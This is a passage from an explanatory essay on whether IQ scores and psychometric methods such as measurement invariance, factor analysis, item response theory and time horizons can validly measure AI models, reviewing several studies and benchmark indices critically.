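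Suppose a machine has an ability of 115 but has seen the puzzles before, and that this raises its intercept by one standard deviation, or 15 points. Its expected score is 15 + 1 × 115, which is 130. Interpreted as a person's score, 130 would place the machine in the top 1 in 44 people, but its ability would place it only in the top 1 in 6.

The loading can differ as well, and a single score cannot show which combination produced it.

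| Intercept | Loading | Ability | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 130 | 130 |
| 15 | 1 | 115 | 130 |
| 80 | 0.5 | 100 | 130 |

With a loading of 0.5, the score also misrepresents progress, because an improvement of ten points in ability adds only five to the score.

To tell these cases apart, researchers apply the equation to each question separately and estimate the intercepts and loadings in both groups. If the loadings match, they can compare differences within each group, but comparing the groups' averages requires equal intercepts too. Meredith's formal definition of 1993 is stricter and requires that, at any given level of ability, the whole distribution of scores be the same in both groups.

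The TrackingAI results suggest how large a shift in the intercept can be. Claude 4.6 Opus presumably had the same reasoning ability whether TrackingAI gave it words or pictures, so the 48-point gap must come from something else. If the whole gap is a shift in the intercept, that shift is more than three standard deviations, far more than in the invented example.

### Earlier exposure to the questions

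In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 136 on the public Mensa test and 116 on the unpublished one, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*. If the two tests are equally well normed, an obvious possible explanation for the 20-point gap is that o3 remembered answers to the public test, but the public test's questions may also have suited the model better.

Keeping test questions offline prevents a model from learning their answers, but it can still practice on thousands of similar puzzles, which tend to combine the same few rules. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, explains that developers can go further by studying the kind of problem a human test contains, working out a general solution themselves and writing it into a program. The developers have then done the reasoning that the test is meant to measure. Chollet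 compares this with ANALOGY, a program that Evans wrote in the 1960s. He proposes using psychometric methods to build new tests for AI that leave out acquired knowledge and focus on how well a system learns new skills.

Exposure can change what a test measures in people too. Cremieux, a pseudonymous blogger, cites a study by Lievens, Reeve and Heggestad of students who took a medical admissions exam twice. The first scores correlated with intelligence but not with memory. On the retest, the correlation with intelligence fell and the one with memory rose sharply. Only the first scores predicted the students' grades over three years. Exposure can therefore make a score both a weaker measure of ability and a worse predictor of other results, which researchers couldn't correct by subtracting the extra points.

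### Calibrated to people

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argue that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and build new tests for it. They compare the practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm: the monitor may show a number, but a zero would not mean that the robot had died.

The argument starts from how psychologists make a test. They define a trait, write questions that should reflect it, and try them on a sample from a particular population, such as English-speaking adults. They then estimate how strongly each question depends on the trait, discard the poor ones, and repeat. The resulting test is valid for that population but may not be valid even for other people, just as the SAT, an American college admissions test, is unsuitable for assessing small children.

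A language model can get an IQ score that doesn't mean what the same score would mean for a person. The questions may relate to the trait being tested differently than they do in people. For example, a model may fail a matrix puzzle only because it can't recognize the shapes. Or the trait itself may not exist in the model in a comparable form, since psychologists derived it from differences between people.

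In an example from personality testing, Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 a 60-statement questionnaire a hundred times. One statement, meant to measure open-mindedness, describes the taker as inventive and good at finding clever ways to do things. In a sample of 470 people, it has a loading of 0.60 on that trait, so the trait explains 36 per cent (0.60²) of the differences in their answers. In GPT-4's answers the loading was 0.25, so the trait explains about 6 per cent of the differences. The researchers had to drop 18 statements from the analysis because GPT-4 gave the same answer to each of them every time.

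Sühr and colleagues take this example as a warning about psychological and educational tests in general, but it is weaker evidence about IQ tests. The questionnaire asks for opinions about oneself, whereas a puzzle has a right answer. A hundred runs of one model are also not a hundred individuals, because the differences between runs come from random word choice. If one person filled in the questionnaire a hundred times, the loadings would probably not match those of a population either. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating a model as a population is debatable.

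Another of their objections also applies less to IQ tests. They point out that a model can get a human-looking average on a personality test by choosing the same option every time, because many people score near the middle of the scale and about half the statements are scored in reverse. Repeating an option will not solve 30 matrix puzzles, so a high score on new puzzles needs some other explanation, even if that explanation is not human-like intelligence.

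Their concern about prediction is harder to dismiss. Language models have done well on the bar exam, which American lawyers have to pass, but a judge in Wyoming sanctioned three lawyers for citing cases that an AI system had invented. The exam doesn't test whether candidates invent cases, because its makers had no reason to expect that from people who know the law well enough to pass.

### Attempts to test invariance

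Cremieux tried to test invariance directly by running Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, 50 times on 26 matrix puzzles written in words, and comparing its answers with people's answers to the same puzzles from an earlier study. In the human data, a single factor fitted very well, and groups of three or four puzzles had loadings on it between 0.77 and 0.90. Claude's answers varied too little from run to run to fit a factor or estimate loadings.

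Cremieux then checked whether the puzzles that people found hard were also hard for Claude. Groups of people with different amounts of training largely found the same puzzles hard, but Claude's pattern of difficulty was essentially unrelated to theirs. The wording of the questions might have caused the difference, so Cremieux gave the same questions to 36 volunteers from the chat service Discord. Their results resembled the other groups' and had a correlation of −0.08 with Claude's.

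Comparing which puzzles are hard for Claude and which are hard for people is a good idea, and the extra group makes the comparison more convincing. But the source is a blog post that its writer allowed an hour for, and it covers one model that is now old, so newer models may differ. With only 26 puzzles, a correlation of −0.08 is compatible with a true value from about −0.45 to 0.32. That range excludes close agreement between Claude and people, but not a modest resemblance.

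In the preprint *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Reddy (2025) makes the much stronger claim that human frameworks are fundamentally incompatible with language models. Reddy scored language models on four of the broad abilities in the CHC model. The main evidence for the claim is a weak correlation of 0.175 between two ways of marking the same answers, by exact match with the answer key and by another AI model's judgement.

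The preprint's figures undermine this conclusion. Its abstract reports exact-match accuracy close to zero on questions of acquired knowledge, but the next sentence reports 100 per cent for every model on the same ability. The printed instructions for the judging model award 1.0 for both correct and incorrect answers. Four of the eight ranked models have IQs of exactly 85, 100 or 115 by both of the preprint's methods, and these scores look more like software defaults than measurements. Gemini 2.5 Flash gets 121 by one method and 81 by the other.

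Reddy also treats perfect scores from eight models as proof that the test is broken, because he calculates that this would happen by chance only once in 10¹²⁰ attempts. That calculation assumes the models toss a coin on every question, so it doesn't apply to models that know the answers. The preprint tests no people and fits no model of invariance, so it can't show that invariance fails. It does contain one useful warning, that exact matching can mark "The capital of France is Paris" as wrong when the key says only "Paris".

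### What would justify a machine IQ

The argument of Sühr and colleagues doesn't fully support the demand in their title. Psychologists regularly take a test from one human population to another and check whether it still works, and researchers could do the same for machines. Until they do, the scores can be read more modestly, as showing that GPT-5.6 solved about as many of certain puzzles as a person in the top 1 per cent would. This reading describes only the results, so it holds whatever the intercept and loading are. But it still requires knowing how people do on the puzzles, and ETtoday's report doesn't describe the human sample used for the unpublished test.

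The rise on that test, from o3's 116 in April 2025 to 136 in July 2026, is also the best evidence against the claim that models only remember answers. If the questions have stayed offline, the newer models must be better at solving puzzles of this kind, though the scores don't show how far that skill extends beyond such puzzles.

Others defend benchmarks as a way to rank models, whatever the scores mean. Sühr and colleagues discuss this view and largely accept it. When researchers rebuilt the question sets of two well-known image benchmarks, the models' accuracy changed but their ranking stayed much the same. But this stability depends on the models having learned from the same data. People have learned from different data, so a person's rank among the models could change from one test to the next.

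To justify calling a score an IQ, researchers would first have to say exactly what took the test, including the model's version, its instructions and the software around it. They would also need to run the test repeatedly. *Google Launches 'Humanity's First Exam' to Test AI Reliability* (Levytam, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind built a benchmark in November 2026 to check whether models answer simple questions consistently across retries and slight changes of wording. To check invariance, researchers would need many different models, and it isn't obvious what a representative sample would be. Sühr and colleagues mention a leaderboard with about 4,500 models, many of which derive from a few originals.

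The questions would have to be new, presented in the same formats to people and machines, and neither too easy nor too hard for either group. Researchers who compare apes with people face the same difficulty, since adults get everything right on tests made for apes. Cremieux suggests giving those tests to preschool children instead, because their abilities overlap with the apes'. With machines, questions hard enough to show differences between models may be suitable only for very able people.

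The effect of exposure to test questions is easier to study in machines than in people. Developers could train two copies of a model on the same data, but add the test questions, or thousands of similar ones, to the training data of one copy. The difference between their scores would directly measure the effect of exposure. Sühr and colleagues consider the ability to run this kind of experiment a major advantage of studying machines.

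The most useful evidence would be whether a machine's score on one test predicts its scores on others. Suppose two tests correlate at 0.5 among people. People who score 130 on one should average about 115 on the other, and 95 per cent of them will score between about 90 and 140. If machines that scored 130 on the first test usually fell within that band on the second, and the same held for many other pairs of tests, their IQ scores would carry some of the information that people's do. Claude 4.6 Opus scored 130 on Mensa puzzles described in words and 82 on the same puzzles shown as pictures. The second score is outside the band, even though two versions of one test should agree much more closely than two different tests.

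## Whether AI systems have a general factor of their own

A person's score on one mental test helps predict their scores on others. If AI systems show the same pattern, researchers could rank them on a scale built without human norms. Developers publish each new model's results on many benchmarks, so researchers can treat the models as test takers and the benchmarks as subtests, and run the same factor analysis that psychologists run on people.

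### One factor in four data sets

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac used test results from March 2024 on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The site listed 3,862 models, but many were near copies of one another, and the strictest of three filters left 591. The models had taken 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge. All 66 correlations between the tests were positive and averaged 0.73, whereas tests given to people typically correlate at 0.45 to 0.50.

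Other researchers found much the same with different models and tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis, analysed 19 short tasks, such as detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) used ten standard benchmarks. Krakauer compiled published scores for 39 models, of which 19 had results on all five of his core benchmarks. The benchmarks cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science.

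| Data set | Models | Tests | Share of the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The shares are not strictly comparable, because Kearns's figure leaves out the variance unique to each task, but all four are above the 40 to 60 per cent usual in people. At a correlation of 0.73, a model one standard deviation above average on one test should be about 0.73 standard deviations above average on another. For a person, it would be about half a standard deviation. Someone who knows how a model did on a few benchmarks can therefore make a fair guess about the rest, which is the main argument for ranking AI systems on one dimension.

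The choice of tests partly explains why scores correlate more strongly among AI systems than among people. Nine of the 12 scores that Ilić and Gignac used come from a single multiple-choice benchmark, MMLU, and none measures spatial ability or memory. Many of the tests are very long, which keeps measurement error low and the correlations high. The average correlation among the six shortest tests was 0.63. The verbal parts of a standard human IQ test correlate at 0.55 to 0.60, so the difference between machines and people is small on similar material.

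Gignac has proposed that "general intelligence" in machines should mean this pattern of positive correlations rather than a particular level of ability. On that definition, a group of very poor models could have general intelligence if the less poor ones were better at every task. The definition is consistent with how psychologists use g, but most people mean something else when they ask whether an AI system is generally intelligent. A factor also describes only how the members of a group differ, so a task that every model fails does not affect it.

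Ilić and Gignac leave open whether the factor reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning learned knowledge and skill. They could hardly have settled it, because none of the 12 tests is a good measure of reasoning on new problems. Krakauer nevertheless cites them as having decided that it reflects achievement.

### How a factor can arise without a shared ability

Psychologists compare people with others of the same age. If they pooled the raw scores of children aged 5 to 15, spelling, arithmetic and the long jump would all correlate, because older children are better at each. A sample of models from several years has the same problem. In Krakauer's data, release date alone accounts for 47 to 72 per cent of the variance in scores, depending on the benchmark. He therefore subtracted the average trend over time and compared how far each model scored above or below the trend for its release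 date. The correlations all stayed positive, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 per cent, so improvement over time explains some of the factor but not most of it.

Models released on the same day can still differ enormously in size, which is measured in parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Kearns found that scores on the dominant factor rose with the logarithm of the parameter count, which accounted for 47 per cent of their variance. Controlling for size reduced the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, about the same as in humans. Nobody seems to have controlled for both date and size, which would probably reduce the correlation further.

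Kearns concludes that the general factor is illusory and merely stands in for model size. In the thesis's preferred analysis, which includes size from the start, three factors replace the dominant one, with 41, 36 and 14 per cent of the shared variance. But that analysis also rescales the scores to allow for guessing and for the limit at 100 per cent. Rescaling alone had already produced three factors with 41, 37 and 14 per cent, so including size did not split the dominant factor.

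A factor can be real even when its cause is known. Jensen would have welcomed a physical property that accounted for nearly half the variance in g. If models get better at most tasks as they get larger, controlling for size removes part of what the factor measures.

Overlapping training data are another possible source of the correlations between test scores. Most language models learn from much the same internet text, and a model that absorbs more of it does better in history, law and biology together. As in Thomson's model, the tests would then correlate because they draw on overlapping elements, even if the models had no common reasoning ability. This requires models to differ in how much they absorb, because models that learned the same things would all get the same scores.

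Developers also prepare their models for well-known benchmarks. A company with the money to prepare for one can usually prepare for all of them, just as a family that pays for tutoring may raise a child's marks in every subject. Tests that developers have less reason to prepare for are therefore more informative. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three neuropsychological tests and gave them to ten models. One is a set of matrix puzzles. Another involves searching boxes for hidden tokens while trying not to open a box that must be empty. The third involves sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning.

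The models' average on these tests correlated 0.86 with their average on 11 standard benchmarks, although with ten models the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.50 to 0.97. Preparation for the benchmarks can't easily explain the correlation. The picture version of the matrix puzzles correlated only 0.09 with the benchmark average, even though matrix puzzles are among the best measures of g in people. Either the puzzles measure something different in models, or ten models were too few to show the correlation.

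### The fall from 92 to 64 per cent

Krakauer argues that the general factor grew stronger until early 2024 and has since weakened. He divided the models by release date and analysed each group on four benchmarks, leaving out graduate-level science.

| Released | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
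| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer says that in the second period every laboratory improved its models the same way, by making them larger and training them on more data, so abilities rose together. Later the laboratories began to specialize. The last group includes the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. He thinks these models separated skill in searching for a solution from breadth of knowledge.

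The last group has only four models, which Krakauer warns is too few to establish a second factor. It is also too few to show that the first one declined. To check his method, he randomly shuffled the scores of seven models, which destroys any real connection between the benchmarks. The first component's share still reached 64 per cent or more in one shuffle out of 20. With four models, chance produces high shares even more easily.

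That leaves the fall from 92 to 80 per cent, which a narrower choice of models could have caused without any change in how abilities are related. Suppose each score is the sum of a model's general level and a part specific to the benchmark. If the specific parts have a standard deviation of 1 and the general level has a standard deviation of s, then

r = s² / (s² + 1)

share of the first component = (1 + 3r) / 4

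for four benchmarks.

| Spread of general level (s) | Correlation between benchmarks | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.90 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.80 | 85% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 63% |

The rows differ only in which models were selected, yet the shares cover the whole range of Krakauer's decline. His second group runs from Llama 2, the weakest model in the sample, to systems such as GPT-4. By the third group, average performance on the five core benchmarks had risen from 59 to 80 per cent, which left less room for models to differ. The same range restriction complicates studies of job performance.

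Krakauer also looked for specialization by subtracting the general factor and correlating what remained. Seven of the ten correlations became negative, with an average of −0.24. He infers that models gain in one area at the expense of another, but the subtraction itself makes the correlations negative. His general score is almost a plain average of the five benchmarks, and a model's deviations from its own average must add up to zero, so a model above its average on one benchmark must be below it on others. For five equally variable benchmarks, the average correlation between these deviations is −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25, almost exactly what he found.

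Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with programming (0.53). The calculation doesn't determine which pairs stay positive, so there may be narrower abilities below the general factor, as in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human abilities. Nineteen AI models are too few to be confident about them.

### What one number leaves out

Several organizations already publish a single score for each model. Epoch AI, an American research institute, calculates its Capabilities Index with a formula much like the one for chess ratings:

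expected benchmark score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should answer half of its questions correctly, and the benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise above that point. Epoch estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope together, from all the results it has, so it can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch fixed them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

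The formula gives each model only one capability, so it treats any unevenness as error. Epoch scores GPT-6 Astra at 166 overall, but at 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. The 20 points between the two reference models took about 14 months of progress, from June 2024 to August 2025. If the separate scores use the same units, the six-point gap between Astra's mathematics and software engineering scores corresponds to about four months of progress at that rate.

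The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis instead combines its tests as a weighted average. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine evaluations in version 5.0.1 of the Intelligence Index, covering knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. The company changes the mixture regularly. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave more weight to tasks that a model carries out in many steps with software tools. After a smaller update in August, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that scores rose slightly but rankings stayed largely the same.

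Larger changes in the weights can reverse a ranking. Suppose one model scores 80 in coding and 60 in general knowledge, and another scores 70 and 72. With equal weights, the second model leads by 71 to 70. If coding counts for 60 per cent, the first leads by 72 to 70.8. Neither order is more correct unless the person using the index has a reason to prefer one set of weights.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* calls the model "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". Astra came first on Epoch's index in September 2026. But Vellum, a company that sells software for building AI applications, reports that Astra scored 61.2 on version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis index, behind three Anthropic models, the best of which, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 65.7. Both rankings can be accurate, because the two indices combine different tests.

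A higher overall score can also hide a decline. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that in long office tasks, Astra analysed material better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but presented the results less well. In a test of factual knowledge, Astra's accuracy rose only modestly, while its hallucination rate fell from 92 to 51 per cent. This rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't answer correctly, including those where it admitted that it didn't know. Someone using the model to look up facts might care more about that improvement than about the overall score.

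### Size, data and training

Researchers can observe the causes of differences much more directly in AI systems than in people. Parameters are usually compared to brain cells or the connections between them. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between parameter count and the general factor, more than twice the 0.24 between brain volume and IQ. But these figures exaggerate how much size matters in machines, because a cause that varies more widely will account for more of the differences. One healthy adult's brain is rarely twice as large as another's, whereas the models in their main comparison ranged from about 100 million to 80 billion parameters.

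Even in that sample, performance rose steeply only up to about ten billion parameters and more slowly after that. Among newer models, size can matter little when other things differ. Willison (2026) notes that Qwen 3.8 27B, which has 27 billion parameters, scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index, one point behind a DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion, or 63 times as many. Very large models often use only some of their parameters for each word, so the difference in the number used may be smaller.

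One reason why size is an unreliable guide is that a large model needs enough data to learn from. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula to their errors in predicting text:

error = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. The first term is the error that remains however good the model is, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two shrink as the model and its data grow, but each increase helps less. Training compute, the total number of operations, is roughly 6 × N × D, so developers with a fixed amount of compute must choose between a larger model and more data.

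| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (operations) | Predicted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.94 |

Hoffmann's team built Chinchilla to test the idea. It was a quarter of Gopher's size and took about as much compute to train, but it answered 67.5 per cent of MMLU questions correctly, compared with 60 per cent for Gopher.

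The human counterpart of training data is experience, including schooling, and a year of school adds perhaps one to five IQ points. People learn from far fewer words than language models do. A child may hear roughly 100 million words before adolescence, and Chinchilla's training data were about 14,000 times as large. But counting words understates what children have to work with, because they also learn by seeing and handling things and start with brains shaped by evolution.

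Training compute depends on both a model's size and the amount of data it is trained on, and no single human trait corresponds to it. According to Kearns, the compute used to train leading language models has grown tenfold about every 1.2 years since 2017. People living at the same time have brains of similar size and, within one country, spend a similar number of years at school. The differences in size and training that separate weak models from strong ones are therefore much smaller among people. Both groups have a general factor, but it comes from largely different kinds of variation in each.

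Ilić and Gignac also suggest that a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, is a rough counterpart to short-term memory. In people, the limit on working memory is closely linked to reasoning, but the box-searching test suggests that a context window is not the same sort of limit. Haznitrama and colleagues gave the models a complete record of their earlier moves, so the models had nothing to remember. Several models still scored close to zero on the hard picture version, while eleven people without such a record scored 0.88 out of 1.

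Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that people have trouble remembering information, while models have trouble manipulating information they already have. Some of the models' trouble may come from reading the pictures. When the researchers added a written description that contained no new information, one of GPT-5's scores rose from 0.63 to 0.99. Only two of the ten models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, tended to do worse under the same conditions as people. For the other eight, the correlation with the human pattern was near zero or negative.

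### Thinking effort

A person who takes a test twice usually gets similar scores, but the same AI model can get very different scores without further training. Users of many reasoning models can choose how much effort the model puts into a problem, which mainly determines how much text it generates before answering. Artificial Analysis reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 on its index at the lowest setting and 58 at the highest. The model's parameters are the same at both settings, so the 23-point difference comes entirely from how it is run.

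More effort does not always help. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for the unfamiliar games described earlier at six effort settings on two harnesses.

| Effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% |
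| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% |

On the Standard harness, Astra did worse with a little effort than with none. Maximum effort cost the least, according to the table, presumably because the model needed fewer moves. On the other harness, which preserves the model's earlier reasoning between moves, the effort setting made hardly any difference. The model may therefore have spent much of its effort on the Standard harness repeating earlier reasoning. Haznitrama and colleagues tested four models with and without reasoning on written matrix puzzles with multiple-choice answers, and the models did better without it.

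The closest human counterpart of a model's effort setting is the time and care a person gives to a problem, not mental speed. Schirner and colleagues found that people with higher general intelligence tend to take longer over hard problems. Other people can't gain the same ability just by taking as long, but extra time seems to do more for some models. Test makers control for time in people by giving everyone the same limit, but there is no obvious equivalent for machines. Two models at their "high" settings may generate very different amounts of text, and one may need far more computing than the other to generate the same amount.

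Varying a model's effort setting can also produce a general factor. Suppose a researcher entered Opus 5.5 in a data set several times, once for each effort setting. If its scores on most benchmarks rose with effort, those benchmarks would correlate positively, and factor analysis would yield a strong general factor even though the sample contained only one model.

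## Placing people and machines by the tasks they can do

A person's IQ depends on how other people did on the same test, whereas a high jumper's result is a height in metres, regardless of how anyone else performs. Some researchers want a scale of this second kind for minds. They would order tasks by difficulty and find the point where a person or machine starts to fail. Such a scale would need no norm sample and could continue past the best human performance, but it would work only if a task's difficulty meant the same thing for people and machines.

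### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Psychologists already have a method for placing test takers and questions on the same scale, called item response theory. It gives each taker an ability, θ, and each question a difficulty, b. In the simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, only the gap between them matters:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

A test-taker whose ability equals a question's difficulty has an even chance of answering it correctly. The chance is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or 73 per cent, if ability is one unit above the difficulty, 88 per cent if it is two units above, and 27 per cent if it is one unit below. Each additional unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7, for any test-taker and any question. The Elo formula for chess has the same form, with an opponent in place of the question, and one unit corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

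Researchers estimate the test takers' abilities and the questions' difficulties together, by finding the values that make the observed right and wrong answers most likely. If the model fits, they can compare test takers who answered different questions. For example, someone who gets half the questions of difficulty 2 right is two units above someone who gets half the questions of difficulty 0 right. This comparison requires other test takers to have attempted both kinds of question, so that the difficulties are on the same scale.

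These units mean more than IQ points do, since each one is a fixed change in the odds. But Gregory Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* that these are the odds of answering test questions correctly, which is not the same as being good at mathematics or whatever the questions are about. The equal steps also depend on the S-shaped curve the model assumes. Other curves can fit the same answers about as well and would space the test takers differently. If some questions separate test takers more sharply than others, the model needs a slope for each question, as in the Epoch Capabilities Index, and a unit of ability no longer changes the odds by the same amount on every question.

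Item response theory can order people by ability, and makers of modern IQ tests use it. In the one-parameter model, people who answer the same questions and get the same number right receive the same ability estimate, so the order is that of their raw scores. This order matches the order of their IQs on that test only among people of the same age, because IQ norms are set separately for each age group.

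### When people and machines find different questions hard

The model assumes that each question has the same difficulty for everybody. Suppose a test mixes questions about counting shapes with questions about chemistry. For people, the counting questions have a difficulty of −1 and the chemistry questions +1. For a certain machine, the difficulties are reversed. A person with an ability of 0 then gets 73 per cent of the counting questions and 27 per cent of the chemistry questions right, while the machine, with the same ability, gets 27 and 73 per cent.

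| Test | Person's score | Machine's score | Machine's ability on the human scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 counting questions, 2 chemistry | 64% | 36% | −1.3 |
| 2 counting questions, 8 chemistry | 36% | 64% | +1.3 |

The last column shows the abilities a psychologist would infer using question difficulties estimated on people. The person correctly gets an ability of 0 on both tests. The machine's estimated ability differs by 2.6 units between the tests, a 13-fold change in its odds of answering correctly, although only the mixture of questions has changed. This is a failure of measurement invariance, and adding more questions of the same two kinds would not fix it.

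Something like this probably happens with real systems. In Cremieux's small experiment, Claude and people found different matrix puzzles hard. According to Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), some tasks in spatial reasoning or intuitive physics are simple for people but not for AI, while AI can quickly do others that would take people an extremely long time. Lewis thinks the main dimension along which people differ is only poorly correlated with the main one along which language models differ. He gives no figure, and the size of the mismatch may well change from one generation of models to the next.

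One response is to estimate a question's difficulty from other features of the task instead of from who answers it correctly.

### Rating what a task demands

A question may be hard because it needs rare knowledge or a long chain of reasoning. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues rate such demands separately. One of the colleagues, José Hernández-Orallo, is a computer scientist who has long worked on measures for all kinds of minds. *Nature* published a version of the paper in 2026.

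The method has 18 scales. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, attention and working out what other people believe. Five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. The researchers also record how easily someone could guess the answer. Each scale runs from 0, meaning the question makes no such demand, to "5 or above". On the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate study.

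GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, used the written descriptions of these levels to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, producing almost 290,000 ratings. Five people also rated a sample and settled their larger disagreements by discussion. GPT-4o's ratings agreed with theirs at 0.86 on average, on an index where anything above 0.7 usually counts as good. All five belonged to the research team, so outsiders' ratings might agree less with GPT-4o's.

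To find a system's ability on one scale, the researchers take the questions on which no other demand is rated higher. They plot the system's success rate at each level and fit an S-shaped curve, and the ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model, correctly answered 62 per cent of the natural science questions chosen this way, and its ability was 4.3. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would lower its average to below 40 per cent but leave its ability at 4.3.

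Zhou and colleagues tested 15 language models. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. Models trained to reason step by step did better at logic, quantities and working out what other people believe, though only about 300 questions tested the last of these.

The ratings also helped predict which questions a model would get right. For each model, the researchers trained a statistical predictor on the ratings and the model's earlier answers. For comparison, they also trained a small language model to make the same predictions from the text of the questions. The table gives the chance that a predictor ranks a question the model got right above one it got wrong, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

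| What the predictor had not seen | From demand ratings | From the question text |
|---|---|---|
| The individual questions | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| The whole task | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| The whole benchmark | 0.75 | 0.69 |

This is good evidence that the ratings capture something that carries over to unfamiliar material, which a plain benchmark average can't do for individual questions. The evidence for the 50 per cent points is less direct, because the predictors used the ratings, not the ability profiles. Six of the scales predicted almost as well as all of them, so the models' results may not require 18 separate abilities. For OpenAI's o1, the strongest model tested, the figure fell from 0.85 to 0.71 on unseen benchmarks. It had answered 84 per cent of all the questions correctly, which left few failures to learn from, and the newest models would leave even fewer. Ability scores above 5 depend partly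 on an assumption, since the researchers fix every curve close to zero at level 20 and give that invented point half of the weight.

Zhou and colleagues call their scales absolute because a system's score doesn't depend on the other systems tested. But the levels still depend on human rank. As a rule of thumb, the team set level l so that about one person in 10^(l−1) would correctly answer a question at that level, so level 3 means 1 in 100 and level 5 means 1 in 10,000. They didn't check this by giving the questions to a sample of people, and one of their own examples suggests that the rule doesn't always hold. They say that a well-known false-belief test, in which a child has to realize that Sally will look for her marble where she left it, may be at level 4 for understanding other minds. By the rule, only 1 person in 1,000 should pass it, but most children do by about the age of five.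 A 4 on one scale may therefore be much harder to reach than a 4 on another.

People could answer the same questions and get profiles in the same way, which would give up to 18 rankings instead of one. Because people's abilities correlate positively, the average of someone's 18 levels would probably track their IQ fairly well. The knowledge scales would weaken that relationship, since a chemist with an IQ of 110 would easily outscore someone with an IQ of 140 who had never studied chemistry.

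### How long a task takes people

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures a task's difficulty by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) define a system's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, in human time, that it has a 50 per cent chance of completing. A system with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes, because the horizon measures the person's working time and not the system's.

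METR's current set has 228 tasks, mostly in software, ranging from looking up a fact to jobs that take a person up to 30 hours. Several engineers typically attempt each task (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which limits the influence of one very slow person. For 29 per cent of the tasks, it had no usable times and used an expert's estimate instead. Leaving out failed attempts probably makes the hardest tasks look shorter than they are, because the people who would have needed longest are the most likely to give up.

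METR then runs each AI system on the tasks several times and fits a curve with the same shape as the one in item response theory, but with the logarithm of human time, t, in place of difficulty:

log-odds of success = α − β × log₂(t)

Here α reflects how capable the system is and β how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. The log-odds are zero when the chance of success is 50 per cent, so the horizon is 2^(α/β). If α is 3.6 and β is 0.6, with time in minutes, the horizon is 2⁶, or 64 minutes. Such a system completes 92 per cent of four-minute tasks and about 14 per cent of tasks that take an eight-and-a-half-hour working day. It succeeds at least 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of 13 minutes or less, about a fifth of its horizon.

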